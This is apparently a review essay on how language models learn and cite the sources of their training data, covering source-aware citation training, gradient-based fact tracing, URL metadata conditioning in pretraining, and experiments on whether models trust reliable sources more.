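Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the model needs several versions of a document to associate its identifier with the facts inside it. This may be because, when the identifier follows every sentence, the model can copy it from earlier in the document every time except the first, so only the opening sentence forces it to recall the identifier. Shuffling the sentences puts different facts first. This would also help explain why documents with more facts were harder to cite, which Khalifa and colleagues attribute to an identifier's limited capacity to represent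 many facts.

Repeating the identifier made the training text about 80 percent longer, and adding the shuffled copies then tripled its length. Training also reduced the model's general ability, which Khalifa and colleagues measured by perplexity on Wikipedia text. Perplexity rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. It rose even without identifiers, since the invented biographies look nothing like ordinary prose, but it rose most when the identifier followed every sentence. The reciting variant was the best compromise between citation and perplexity. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that developers could limit these drawbacks by labelling only sources they already consider reliable.

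### From biographies to real documents

Each sentence in BioCite states one fact about one person in a fixed pattern. Real documents are longer, and a question about a document may depend on details from several paragraphs. In *CitePretrain*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether the approach also works on them.

Their benchmark contains about 390 million tokens from four kinds of document. Three are typical pretraining material: Wikipedia articles, pages from the web archive Common Crawl, and scientific papers. The fourth comes from RepliQA, a set of fictional documents written after the models' training cutoff. Questions about Wikipedia and the web need long answers with several citations, while those about papers and the fictional documents need one fact and one source.

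Document titles serve as the identifiers, and a language model wrote new ones where a title was missing or duplicated. In a preliminary test, a one-billion-parameter model could recover 53.3 percent of titles from the document's text after training, compared with 2.0 percent of numeric identifiers that encoded the document's topic. As in the earlier work, the software restricts citations to identifiers in the collection.

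What Huang and colleagues call Passive Indexing is close to the earlier method. They append the title to each stretch of text and leave the model to form the connection. Active Indexing adds practice material that another language model writes from the documents, and it works in two directions:

- From source to fact. The writer model picks out important names and concepts in a document, then writes questions that mention the title, together with detailed answers. An example asks how the television series *Alias Smith and Jones* fits into Jack Arnold's career "as described in" the article about him.
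- From fact to source. A search program groups related passages from two to four documents. The writer model then composes a task that requires combining them, and an answer that cites a title for every claim.

The practice material came to 2.75 billion tokens, about seven times the original collection. (Putting a web address in front of each document, a much cheaper label, can steer a model but does not teach it to cite, Huang and colleagues note.)

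The table gives citation precision in percent, first with Passive and then with Active Indexing. For long answers this is the share of citations that support their claims, as judged by another model. For short answers it is the share that match the document the question came from.

| Model | Wikipedia | Common Crawl | Scientific papers | Fictional documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5, 3 billion parameters | 17.1 → 23.9 | 7.1 → 19.7 | 1.1 → 20.0 | 1.8 → 10.5 |
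| Qwen-2.5, 7 billion | 24.1 → 30.9 | 8.9 → 29.3 | 2.4 → 32.6 | 2.4 → 24.4 |
| Qwen-2.5, 14 billion | 27.1 → 40.9 | 9.3 → 33.2 | 2.3 → 34.8 | 2.0 → 30.8 |
| Llama-3.2, 3 billion | 18.5 → 29.0 | 7.1 → 25.9 | 1.8 → 13.2 | 1.8 → 13.9 |
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion | 27.8 → 31.7 | 9.3 → 30.7 | 3.6 → 39.3 | 1.9 → 36.2 |

Passive Indexing barely works outside Wikipedia, and a larger model hardly helps. With Active Indexing, precision rises with model size in every column. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored only 2.5 percent on both papers and fictional documents when the title was inserted after each fact, a method that had worked well on the biographies. I think this is the most important correction to the earlier study, whose success seems to have depended partly on the rigid form of its sentences.

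Wikipedia is the exception because its titles are easy to guess. The same Qwen model reached 20.0 percent on Wikipedia without any indexing. GPT-4.1, given a few examples, reached 23.0 percent on Wikipedia and zero on the papers, although its answers about the papers scored 93.0 for accuracy. The comparison is a little unfair, since GPT-4.1 was not trained on this collection or restricted to the list of titles.

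### What the extra practice does

Extra training on the same labelled text does not explain Active Indexing's gains. On the fictional documents, extra passes with Passive Indexing raised the share of titles the model could name from a complete document from 27.0 to 74.6 percent. But when given only a question and its own answer, the model named the right title 6.0 percent of the time, down from 7.8. The actively indexed model named the right title 95.2 percent of the time from the complete document and 54.2 percent from the question and its answer. A model can thus memorise a document's title and still fail to cite it when answering a question.

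Rewording the facts without practice in citing them also did worse than Active Indexing. For the 7-billion-parameter model on fictional documents, practice from fact to source gave a precision of 21.6 percent, compared with 12.6 percent for practice from source to fact and 24.4 percent for both together. Precision was still rising when Huang and colleagues expanded the practice material to 16 times the size of the original documents.

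Since titles describe their documents, the model might choose the title that best fits its answer. Huang and colleagues tested this by ranking all 6,822 titles of the fictional documents by their similarity in meaning to each question and answer. On average, the correct title ranked 208th. Precision was 55.9 percent where the correct title was among the closest matches and 40.0 percent where it was furthest away. So the model uses this similarity, but it has also learned something more specific.

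Some errors look like guesses from the title. When asked how Boston was addressing the digital divide, a model cited "Integrative Technologies in Smart City Infrastructure" rather than the document about Boston's infrastructure plans. Another answer, on why online communities decline as they grow, was broadly correct but repeatedly cited a document about the far right in Canada.

The longest training run took 320 hours of processor time on Nvidia H200 chips, compared with 43 hours for Passive Indexing on a model of the same size. The effect on general ability was less alarming than in the earlier study. In a separate run on the fictional documents alone, perplexity on Wikipedia rose from 6.7 to 32.2 without titles, to 54.3 with Passive Indexing and to 26.5 with Active Indexing. Most of the damage therefore came from training on a narrow collection. Quiz accuracy fell from 56.0 percent to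 around 50 percent in every version.

### Labels for whole datasets

A developer tracing the cause of a model's bad behaviour may need only the name of a dataset. In *DebugLM*, Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave each of five datasets a tag and trained two 8-billion-parameter models to add the right tag to their answers whenever the prompt began with a special marker. On new questions, the models named the right dataset about 96 percent of the time.

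This task is far easier than finding one document among 100,000, and the high score is weak evidence that the model remembers where a fact came from. One of the datasets contains medical advice and another concerns invented authors, so the topic often reveals which dataset a response came from. Mo and colleagues trained a separate one-billion-parameter classifier to sort the responses by dataset, and it was right about 98 percent of the time without access to the larger model's weights.

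The DebugLM paper argues that its models rely on stored knowledge of provenance. In a test using multiple-choice versions of two datasets, where each answer was a single letter, methods that match answers to datasets became much less accurate, while DebugLM stayed accurate. But DebugLM could also see the question, and a medical question identifies the medical dataset whatever letter follows it. DebugLM also stayed at 100 percent accuracy on reworded questions about invented authors, but rewording does not remove the topic either.

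The tags also worked at a finer scale, with 199 separate ones for the invented authors. Mo and colleagues acknowledge that it is an open question whether the tags would work for millions of overlapping sources.

### A supporting document need not be the cause

All of these methods reward a model for naming a document that contains its answer, but the model may have learned the answer elsewhere. A document supports an answer if a reader could find the answer there. In the sense most researchers use, a document caused an answer if the same model, trained without that document, would no longer give that answer.

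Each fact in BioCite occurs in only one document by design, so a model that knows the fact must have learned it from that document. Ordinary facts can appear in many documents. Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026), in *NanoKnow*, searched the 97 million documents that a family of small open models was trained on for answers to real questions. Most of the answers they found appeared in 20 documents or fewer, but some appeared in more than 50. They checked at most 100 documents per question, so the true numbers could be higher. The larger models were more than twice as accurate on the most frequent answers as on the rarest.

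If 50 documents in the training data state a fact, removing any one of them probably won't change the model's answer. By the definition above, none of the 50 caused the answer, although together they did. A citation to one of them can therefore be good evidence for the fact without adequately explaining how the model learned it.

Research on fact tracing addresses the causal question directly. Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, defined the task as finding the training examples that taught a model to make a particular assertion. One family of methods uses gradients, which show how each weight would have to change to make a piece of text more likely. For a training example z and a test question q, the method called TracIn computes

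I(z, q) = Σₖ ∇L(q, θₖ) · ∇L(z, θₖ)

where L is the model's prediction error and the θₖ are its weights at several points during training. The product is large and positive when learning z moves the weights in a direction that also reduces the error on q.

To know in advance which sentences taught a model a given fact, Akyürek and colleagues looked for facts that the model got wrong, trained it on sentences stating them, and kept the facts it then got right. They compared the gradient method with BM25, a standard search formula that ranks texts by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. BM25 doesn't use the model, but it scored 77.6 on a scale where 100 means that a correct sentence always comes first. The best combination of model-based methods scored 67.7.

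On invented facts with varied wording, the order reversed, with TracIn scoring 100 and BM25 scoring 87.7. One reason may be that a model has already partly learned many real facts before the extra training, so the new sentences add little. Akyürek and colleagues call this saturation.

The benchmark's scoring helps explain the first result. According to the task description in *TRAK* (2023), fact tracing aims to find the examples that cause a model to state a fact, but the benchmark scores a method on finding texts that express the fact, which a search formula is good at. *DATE-LM* (2025) reports that BM25 is still far ahead on a version of the same benchmark with newer one-billion-parameter models. For one of these models, BM25 placed 78 percent of the supporting examples in its top 50, compared with 23 percent for the best gradient method.

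### How far the two come apart

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, measured support and influence separately. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on C4, a collection of 365 million web passages, and traced 5,415 facts with TrackStar, a gradient method they developed. To measure influence, they trained the finished model for one more step on a retrieved passage and recorded how much the probability of the right answer rose.

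The first search covered 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, with the supporting ones already marked, and the second covered all of C4. In the table, "support" is the share of facts for which at least one of the top ten passages states the fact. "Influence" is the average rise in probability. Gecko is a search model that compares meanings rather than words.

| Passages chosen by | Wikipedia, support | Wikipedia, influence | C4, support | C4, influence |
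|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 77.3% | +0.41% | 84.5% | +0.83% |
| Gecko | 79.4% | +0.31% | 82.6% | +0.54% |
| TrackStar | 49.6% | +0.90% | 51.5% | +2.11% |
| The marks in the data | 100% | +0.52% | not available | not available |

TrackStar's passages stated the fact much less often than BM25's, but on C4 they affected the model about two and a half times as much. They also had more effect than Wikipedia sentences known to state the fact. Teaching a model a fact evidently takes more than showing it a sentence that states it.

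Chang and colleagues found that, for moderately common facts, nearly 40 percent of the influential passages stated the fact and about another 40 percent mentioned at least part of a name in it. The model seemed to learn a general expectation from some of these, for instance that the answer to a question about a language is often English. Others allowed a guess from a name. The top passage for the claim that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa was about a different Alemayehu. Others supported an inference. A passage saying that a Dutch writer was born in Amsterdam helped the model name his native language. A few were irrelevant.

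A model that must always cite a document will cite one even when it is guessing from partial information. When Chang and colleagues traced 1,592 of a model's wrong answers, they found a passage stating the model's answer for only 28.5 percent, and many of those answers were defensible alternatives, such as "actor" for the comedian Ricky Gervais. Most of the rest seem to be guesses from partial information, which no single document states.

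These figures measure how one more training step on a passage would affect the finished model, not how the passage affected it during training. If the model learned a fact from a passage early on, that passage may have nothing left to add. Chang and colleagues suspect that this partly explains the odd result that, for the most common facts, influential passages stated the fact less often. They also found that influence and support matched more closely as models grew and trained for longer. Their largest model had only 8 billion parameters, so the gap between influence and support could be smaller in current systems.

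Part of the gap may also come from poor measurement. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, trained models on made-up functions, so the models must have learned each function from the documents that taught it. The gradient method TRAK found about 90 percent of these documents when there was one per function, but less than 10 percent when there were 50.

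The evidence was in a few tokens of each document, so averaging over all the tokens obscured it. Yu and colleagues changed the formula to stop discounting words the model had learned to predict with confidence, and to count only the ten highest-scoring tokens. Several gradient methods then found nearly all of the right documents on this task.

They also ran the test the causal definition requires. Using the benchmark from 2022, they removed the top-ranked documents, retrained the model and measured how many facts it lost. When they removed the most documents, accuracy fell by 8 percent with TRAK's original ranking and by 40 percent with the corrected formula. Retraining takes far too much compute for large models. Unlearning, which tries to erase the effect of some data from a finished model, takes less, but *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) warns that the suppressed behaviour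 can return and that related knowledge can be damaged.

### What a learned citation establishes

Huang and colleagues argue that Active Indexing closes the gap because the model learns each fact together with the document's title. In their view, a correct title is then evidence that the document supports the fact and that the model learned the fact there. Their experiments do not establish the second claim, because they did not remove the cited documents and retrain the model. There are good reasons to expect that a model retrained without those documents would still give many of the same answers.

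The models had learned much of Wikipedia before indexing began, so indexing could attach titles to existing knowledge. Most of the text in Active Indexing is also practice material that restates the facts many times. If a model learned a fact from that material, the cited document is only an indirect source, because the model learned from another model's paraphrase of it.

The fictional documents provide the clearest test, since the model could not have learned their contents anywhere else. Yet the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model answered 24.2 percent of the questions about them correctly without ever seeing them, compared with 31.9 percent after Active Indexing. Some correct answers must come from plausible guesses or generous grading. When the model correctly cites a document for such an answer, the document supports the answer, but the model may not have learned anything from it.

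Scoring can also be too strict. Huang and colleagues found that in 7 percent of cases the model cited a document that supported its answer but was not the one the question came from. Their main measure counts these citations as mistakes, though they aren't mistakes for a reader.

How much this matters depends on what the citation is for. *Data Citation for Large Language Models* (Silvello, 2026) distinguishes verification from credit and provenance. For verification, any reliable document that states the fact is enough, and the model need not remember that document. *OLMoTrace* (2025) describes a system that searches all the training data of several open models for word-for-word matches with their output while the user waits. A search engine can also supply evidence from outside the training data. Huang and colleagues' system correctly answered 62.2 percent of the questions about fictional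 documents when it had good search results, about twice as many as from memory, but only 19.8 percent when the results were poor. Learned citations could therefore still be useful as a fallback.

Credit and provenance require the documents the model actually learned from, and Silvello lists turning estimates of influence into usable references as an unsolved problem. If a model cites one document for a false claim that it also learned from 20 others, a developer who deletes the cited document and retrains the model may well see the claim come back.

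## Pretraining with the web address attached to each document

Source-aware training puts a document's identifier after its text and trains the model to output it. Other researchers put a label before the text without training the model to output it. The label is usually a web address, which is readily available because most pretraining collections come from web crawls that record it. The aim is for the model to learn more from the same amount of text, rather than to cite documents, which Khalifa and colleagues found a model rarely learns to do when the identifier comes at the start.

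### Predicting text given its source

With an address c in front of a document, a model predicts each token xₜ from the address as well as from the earlier tokens. Training then maximises the second of these sums instead of the first, which is the usual one:

Σₜ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Σₜ log P(xₜ | c, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Both sums cover only the document's own tokens, so the model isn't trained to predict the address. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the effect of the address with web pages about Apple's Tim Cook, which range from biographies to a meme that reads "Tim doesn't cook anymore". After the word "Tim", a model without the address has to assign probability to continuations from both kinds of page, but a model given an encyclopedia's address can mostly rule out the meme.

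An ordinary model in effect has to guess the source as it reads. By the rules of probability, its prediction is an average over the possible sources, weighted by how likely each one is given the text so far:

P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) = Σ_c P(c | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) · P(xₜ | c, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

The address makes the first factor unnecessary. A model trained this way is trained extensively to predict text from a known source, but much less to infer the source from the text.

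### MeCo

Gao and colleagues call their method MeCo, for "metadata conditioning then cooldown". For the first 90 percent of training, each document starts with a line such as "URL: en.wikipedia.org", which names the site but not the page. The last 10 percent, the cooldown, uses documents without addresses.

The main experiment used a model with 1.6 billion parameters, trained on DCLM, a filtered collection of web pages. The table gives the model's average accuracy on ten benchmarks of knowledge and common sense, with no web address in the test prompts.

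| Training | Tokens | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 160 billion | 55.7 |
| Standard, with more data | 240 billion | 56.7 |
| Addresses throughout | 160 billion | 50.3 |
| 90 percent with addresses, 10 percent without, mixed together | 160 billion | 56.4 |
| MeCo | 160 billion | 56.7 |

MeCo matched the standard model trained on 240 billion tokens with a third less data. The third row shows why the cooldown is needed. A model that has always seen an address in training does badly without one. Its accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, was 37.2 percent, compared with 64.8 percent for the standard model. A cooldown of 20 percent worked about as well as one of 10 percent, and a longer one was slightly worse.

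The gains were between 0.6 and 1.1 points for larger models and for two other web collections, but only 0.2 points for a model with 600 million parameters. Gao and colleagues ran each experiment once. To estimate the noise, they repeated the last tenth of a standard run with different data, and the average score varied by about 0.1 points. That estimate leaves out variation from the first nine tenths, so the 0.2-point gain could be noise. MeCo also did not make the model better at predicting ordinary text, with a perplexity of 13.3 compared with 13.2 after standard training.

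Gao and colleagues also replaced each site's name with a random string, such as "7dsjuj3a-olp0", and the average score stayed at 56.7. The names' meaning therefore can't explain the gain, which seems to come from showing the model which documents belong together. Topic labels written by another model, such as "technology leader biography", worked nearly as well (56.6), though producing them took about as much computing as training the model. Keeping only the ending of the address, such as "org", gave 56.2.

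Gao and colleagues suggest two explanations but don't know which is right. The model may learn to prioritise useful groups of documents, or the labels may just help it organise what it learns.

### Naming an address at the time of use

A user can also put an address in front of a prompt. Without worked examples in the prompt, MeCo's accuracy on CommonsenseQA was 54.7 percent with no address, 60.9 percent with the address of Fact Monster, a trivia site, and 53.6 percent with the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive content. In open-ended generation, Wikipedia's address made the text of both MeCo and the standard model less toxic, with a larger reduction for MeCo.

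Made-up addresses also work. Gao and colleagues invented a suitable one for each benchmark, such as www.factquizmaster.com, and MeCo's average score rose from 56.7 to 57.2. The standard model gained only 0.1 points.

Naming a source changes the answers, and the effect is larger after training with addresses. The made-up addresses must work through the words in them, such as "fact" and "quiz", because the model saw no documents from those sites. Fact Monster's real address could work the same way, as a hint that a correct answer should follow. A cleaner test would use the model trained with random strings in place of addresses, since the strings have no meaning of their own. If Fact Monster's string improved the answers, the improvement would have to come from something the model learned from the site's pages.

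### Other labels and other positions

Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, compared three labels: the full page address, a quality score from 0 to 5, and one of 576 combinations of topic and format. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages, leaving a random tenth of the text unlabelled throughout.

Only the address sped up training. With it, a model needed 60 billion tokens to match the benchmark average that the standard model reached after 100 billion. At the end of training, with five worked examples in the prompt, it scored 47.8, against 46.7 for the standard model. Without examples, the scores were 46.9 and 46.7. Adding the quality score to the address removed the gain.

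In the same study, MeCo did not improve on standard training. Fan and colleagues mention differences in data, models and testing software as possible reasons. I am more confident that addresses can help than I am in any particular figure for the saving.

The other labels did have a use. When the prompt included a suitable label, all three kinds of model scored higher, and the one trained with addresses rose from 47.8 to 48.3. Fan and colleagues also strengthened the effect of a label by exaggerating the difference it makes to the model's scores for the next token:

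adjusted score = score without label + γ · (score with label − score without label)

With γ = 1, the label has its ordinary effect, and they mostly used γ = 1.5. They found that topic and format labels effectively steer the text a model writes, even though these labels had not sped up its training.

The other labels failed because they weren't detailed enough. In *Beyond URLs*, a follow-up with the same setup, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) point out that the collection keeps only pages with a quality score of 3 or more, so the rounded scores sort documents into just three groups. With a finer score, from 25 to 50, the model again needed only 60 billion tokens. With free-form topic labels it needed 80 billion. Using the address and the finer quality score together gave no lasting extra benefit.

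*Beyond URLs* also trained models with only part of the address attached. The average was 47.7 with the whole address, 47.2 with only the site's name, and 46.9 with only the rest, which identifies the page. The page part often summarises the content, so the model can copy words from it. The paper attributes the faster fall in training loss to this copying, which has little to do with knowing where a text comes from.

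A label can also go after the document, so that the model learns to predict it from the text, much as in source-aware training. In this position, free-form topic labels and the coarse quality score each let a model match standard training with 20 percent fewer tokens. The address, however, improved benchmark scores least when placed at the end, with a final average of 46.8, almost the same as with no label.

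### Working out the source from a short text

A model that always receives a label may never learn to work without one. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, tested this with artificial languages. Each sentence came from one of 32 grammars, defined by five choices, each between two sets of rules. The label listed some or all of those choices. Half of the training sentences had blanks in place of the label.

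Labels reduced the model's prediction error only if it also received them during testing. Without them, its average error was about the same as that of a model trained without labels, but the two differed greatly at the start of a sentence. Given five tokens, a model trained without labels completed 81 percent of sentences grammatically, while one trained with full labels completed none. Given 25 tokens, the figures were 82 and 83 percent.

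Probes showed the same pattern. When a prompt had only five tokens, a probe could hardly do better than chance at reading the grammar from the activations of a model trained with full labels. By 50 or 100 tokens, that model had largely caught up. One would expect this if labels deprive a model of practice at inferring the source. It also fits the finding that addresses helped on real benchmarks only when the prompt included five examples, although those examples may have helped for other reasons.

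In *Beyond URLs*, probes identified the author of a *Guardian* article, and the quality of a web page, more accurately in models trained with addresses than in the standard model. This does not necessarily contradict the artificial experiment, because the probes used up to 100 tokens of text, by which point the models in that experiment had mostly recovered. Both studies probed for the source of text in the prompt, and neither tested whether a model retains the source of a claim it learned in training.

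### Storing facts amid junk

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, directly measured how many facts a model has stored, which benchmark averages don't show. They used invented biographies giving details such as a person's birth date, university and employer. Apart from the name, each biography contains about 47.6 bits of information. From a model's errors, they calculated how many bits it must have stored and divided that by its number of parameters. The result was about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times.

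They then added junk data, so that useful biographies supplied only one eighth of the training tokens. The rest came from biographies of 100 million other people, each of whom rarely appeared. When each useful fact appeared 100 times, the model's capacity for useful facts was 20 times lower than it had been without junk. Even when each useful fact appeared 300 times, capacity was only a third of what it had been with 100 appearances and no junk.

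When each useful biography appeared 100 times, putting a special token at the start of it reduced the loss in stored knowledge from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. With 300 appearances and the token, the model stored as much as it had from 100 appearances without junk. Nobody told the model that the token marked useful text. Presumably the token helps because marked facts recur and unmarked ones almost never do, so only the marked ones are worth storing. In another experiment that supports this explanation, junk consisting of just 1,000 people's biographies, repeated over and over, did no harm even without the token.

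Allen-Zhu and Li recommend that developers put domain names such as wikipedia.org in front of all training text, so that models can learn which sites are rich in knowledge. This is a reasonable extrapolation from an experiment that used no domain names. Instead, one token marked all of the useful text and none of the junk, whereas real sites usually contain some of each. The experiment also measured how many facts a model stored, but not whether it could identify which ones had appeared with the token, so the token could influence what a model learns without the model associating it with any particular fact.

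### From whole sites to single facts

To test whether a model connects particular facts with particular sources, researchers need questions whose answers depend on the source. *MAPLE* (Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos, 2026) comes closest to this. The researchers trained models on news articles preceded by the web address, country and continent, and asked 1,700 questions whose answers differ between countries, such as when the school year starts. They measured how often a model's preference between two answers changed correctly with the country named in the prompt.

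Training with these labels raised the rate from 6.0 to 7.8 percent in models with one billion parameters, and from 21.4 to 24.1 percent in models with three billion. All of these models received the country in the prompt, so the difference comes from training, though the researchers trained only one model of each kind. The labels seem to help a model choose the fact that fits a place, but most of the switching happened without them. In a separate test of how well models predicted news text, the address alone provided most of the benefit, perhaps because it often reveals both the country and the newspaper. The result concerns only places, because Mukherjee and colleagues did not ask the models what a particular newspaper had reported.

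Reporting a source is a further step, and a label at the start of a document gives a model little practice at it. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a large open model trained with the content type, language, domain and source in front of each text. For roughly the first 3.8 trillion tokens, its developers also trained it to predict these labels. Because the labels came before the text, this could teach the model only which labels were common. The report doesn't compare the model with one trained without labels.

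A model can also benefit from extra material in training without being able to reproduce it. Zhu, Panigrahi and Arora (2025), in *On the Power of Context-Enhanced Learning in LLMs*, studied training in which the text is preceded by helpful material that the model never has to predict. They proved that, in a simplified setting, such training can require exponentially fewer examples. In their experiments, the material appeared hard to detect or recover from the model afterwards. They used a multi-step reasoning task rather than web addresses, but a site's name in MeCo has the same role, because it helps the model predict the text and the model never has to produce the name.

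## Whether the source changes how much a model learns from a claim

In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment with junk data, a special token helped a model store useful biographies, probably because the marked facts kept recurring. A source's reliability can also matter. If one website's pages usually agree with the rest of the training data and another's usually contradict it, a model might learn more from a new page on the first site, even if nothing else in the data confirms or refutes either page.

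Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, found that a claim's source had a small effect on how much a model learned from it in an artificial setting. Meta-learning means learning how to learn, and they call it implicit because ordinary training produces it, without an algorithm designed for the purpose. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used more realistic documents and found that the apparent credibility of the people and institutions in them made no clear difference.

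### Two tags and two stages

Krasheninnikov and colleagues gave each of 4,000 famous people a random string as an alias. Their training text contains two kinds of document. A definition links an alias to a person. A question-and-answer pair gives one detail about that person, such as an occupation, and refers to them only by the alias. Every definition begins with a tag, a random six-character string that stands in for a source.

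In stage one, the reliable tag appears only on definitions that fit the question-and-answer pairs, and the unreliable tag only on definitions that conflict with them. In stage two, the model trains on definitions of new aliases with the same two tags, but no question-and-answer pairs. Nothing in stage two shows which tag is reliable, so any difference in how much the model learns from the two kinds of definitions must come from stage one. In the table, "kvtqzo" and "wmhupe" stand for the two tags.

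| | Reliable tag | Unreliable tag |
|---|---|---|
| Stage one, definition | kvtqzo xyz Cleopatra | wmhupe abc Socrates |
| Stage one, other data | xyz was a queen | abc lived in the UK |
| Stage two, definition | kvtqzo bgn Darwin | wmhupe qwe Curie |
| Test question | What did bgn do? | What did qwe do? |
| Answer if the model internalized the definition | Scientist | Scientist |
| Answer in the paper's illustration | Scientist | King |

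Treating xyz as Cleopatra helps a model predict the answers about xyz, but treating abc as Socrates makes its predictions about abc worse. Stage two then presents Darwin and Curie identically except for the tag. The test questions contain neither the tag nor the definition, so the prompt contains no hint about the source.

The main experiment used Pythia 2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, and six questions about each person, covering gender, birth, death, region, occupation and nationality. Each tag marked the definitions of 1,000 people in stage one and 320 others in stage two. Krasheninnikov and colleagues repeated the experiment 20 times with new aliases, tags and groupings, so the result can't depend on an accidental property of one string.

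After stage two, the model answered questions about aliases more accurately when the definitions had the reliable tag. The difference was small but statistically significant. It was larger for questions that asked directly for the name behind an alias, although overall accuracy on those questions was lower. During training, the model learned to predict both kinds of definition about equally well, so it evidently memorised the definitions from the unreliable source too but used them less in its answers.

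Even in stage one, the model did not completely ignore the unreliable source. Definitions that conflicted with the answers made it slightly less accurate on held-out questions than having no definition did. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that the model associates an alias with a name simply because the two appear together.

### What makes the effect stronger or weaker

The effect shrank when Krasheninnikov and colleagues made the tags less reliable. When each tag was right half the time, the model treated them the same and relied only on whether a definition fitted the other data. When each tag was right 95 percent of the time, the model internalized wrong definitions with the usually reliable tag more than correct ones with the usually unreliable tag. A source's good record can therefore lead a model to accept a claim that other training data contradicts.

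The effect also depends on word order. It appeared with the standard order of tag, alias, name, and also with alias, tag, name. When the alias came after the name, the model learned the definitions badly and showed no effect on the naming question. This fits the "reversal curse", the finding that a model trained on "A is B" often fails to learn "B is A".

With the tag at the very end, the effect disappeared on the naming question and was weak on the others. A tag at the end can't influence the model's prediction of the name, which comes before it. By the same reasoning, "According to Ptolemy, the Sun orbits the Earth" should give a model more opportunity to use the source than "The Sun orbits the Earth, according to Ptolemy", though the experiment did not test such sentences.

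The effect was stronger in larger models and first became noticeable at one billion parameters. This may be partly because only larger models have learned enough about the people to identify which answers fit them. Larger training batches weakened the effect. It essentially disappeared when each step used the whole dataset, but models trained that way also did worse on every kind of question.

The effect also appeared when the questions were about films and books instead of famous people, and when the model was Llama 2 7B. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found a weak version in a tiny model trained from scratch, where aliases stood for numbers and the questions were about whether a number was in a list. The effect also appeared in an image classifier, with patterns of pixels as tags.

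In stage two, some definitions had a third tag that the model had never seen. On the naming question, the model did better with this new tag than with the reliable one, which doesn't fit a simple account of trust. Krasheninnikov and colleagues can't explain this result, and when they trained on the data from both stages together, the model did better with the reliable tag.

On the naming question, the two-stage experiment shows that the model learns less from definitions with the unreliable tag than from those with the reliable one, but not that a good record makes it learn more than it would from an unknown source. One possible reason is that the stage-one questions asked about dates and occupations, never for a name. This may have taught the model to use tagged definitions for those kinds of questions and made it less ready to give names when a definition had either of the old tags.

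### Two possible mechanisms

Krasheninnikov and colleagues propose two explanations, which could both be true. The first, gradient alignment, concerns what happens during training. A training step on a definition d also changes how well the model predicts a question-and-answer pair q. For a small step of size η in plain gradient descent, the change is roughly

L(q) after the step ≈ L(q) before it − η · ∇L(q) · ∇L(d)

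where L is again the prediction error and the last term contains the same product of gradients as TracIn. Learning the definition therefore improves the answer when the two gradients are aligned, meaning that they point in similar directions.

With the reliable tag, such alignment is useful in stage one, because the definitions help to predict the answers. With the unreliable tag, it would push the answers the wrong way. The model could therefore end stage one with weights for which a step on any new definition with the reliable tag also improves the answers about that alias. To test this, Krasheninnikov and colleagues calculated

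alignment = (1/n) Σᵢ (1/k) Σⱼ ρ(∇dᵢ, ∇qᵢⱼ)

for n definitions with k questions each, where ρ measures how similar two gradients are. They used definitions from stage two in models that had completed only stage one. The gradients were indeed more aligned for the reliable tag, judged by their angle or their product. The distance between them showed no difference or the opposite one, perhaps because the gradients for the reliable tag were larger.

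The batch-size result is weaker evidence for the same explanation. Training on small random batches is known to favour weights at which gradients from different examples agree, and this tendency weakens as batches grow. But large batches also impaired learning in general, so they could have reduced the effect for another reason. The measurements support alignment as part of the mechanism but don't show what causes the alignment.

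Under the second explanation, selective retrieval, the model may store definitions with different tags in different places and learn in stage one to draw on the reliable ones when answering. New definitions with the reliable tag would then be stored where the model already retrieves answers.

If the model retrieved the tag itself and used it to determine whether to rely on a definition, a probe should be able to read the tag from the model's activations as it answers. Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested this with aliases from stage one. In the standard word order, the probe did no better than chance, and it could not detect whether an alias had been given a definition. When the alias came before the tag, the probe succeeded.

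Since the source affected learning in both orders, the effect doesn't seem to require a readable record of the source when the model answers. This resembles the earlier gossip site case, where a model discounts a source without storing which claims came from it. The evidence is limited because a simple probe can miss information stored in a more complicated form.

Another possible explanation is that the model learned that one tag means "is" and the other "is not", or that one marks a statement as true and the other as false. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) similarly describes the result as an inference about which sources are reliable. Krasheninnikov and colleagues find the idea useful but say it wouldn't have let them predict the result, since nothing in training rewards the model for applying those meanings to new definitions. When they trained a model on definitions that used the words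 "is" and "is not", it learned the positive statements better than the negative ones when tested with naming questions, but not when tested on attributes such as the country where a person lived.

### Invented news outlets

Two other studies used named sources. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Cooper Stickland and colleagues (2023) trained the largest GPT-3 model on descriptions of 60 fictional chatbots. For each chatbot, two invented outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, gave different descriptions. For 40 of the chatbots, the training data also included descriptions without a source, which agreed with one outlet or the other. They then tested which outlet's description the model gave for the remaining 20.

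| Share of unsourced descriptions that agreed with TechNews | Share of the model's answers that matched TechNews |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

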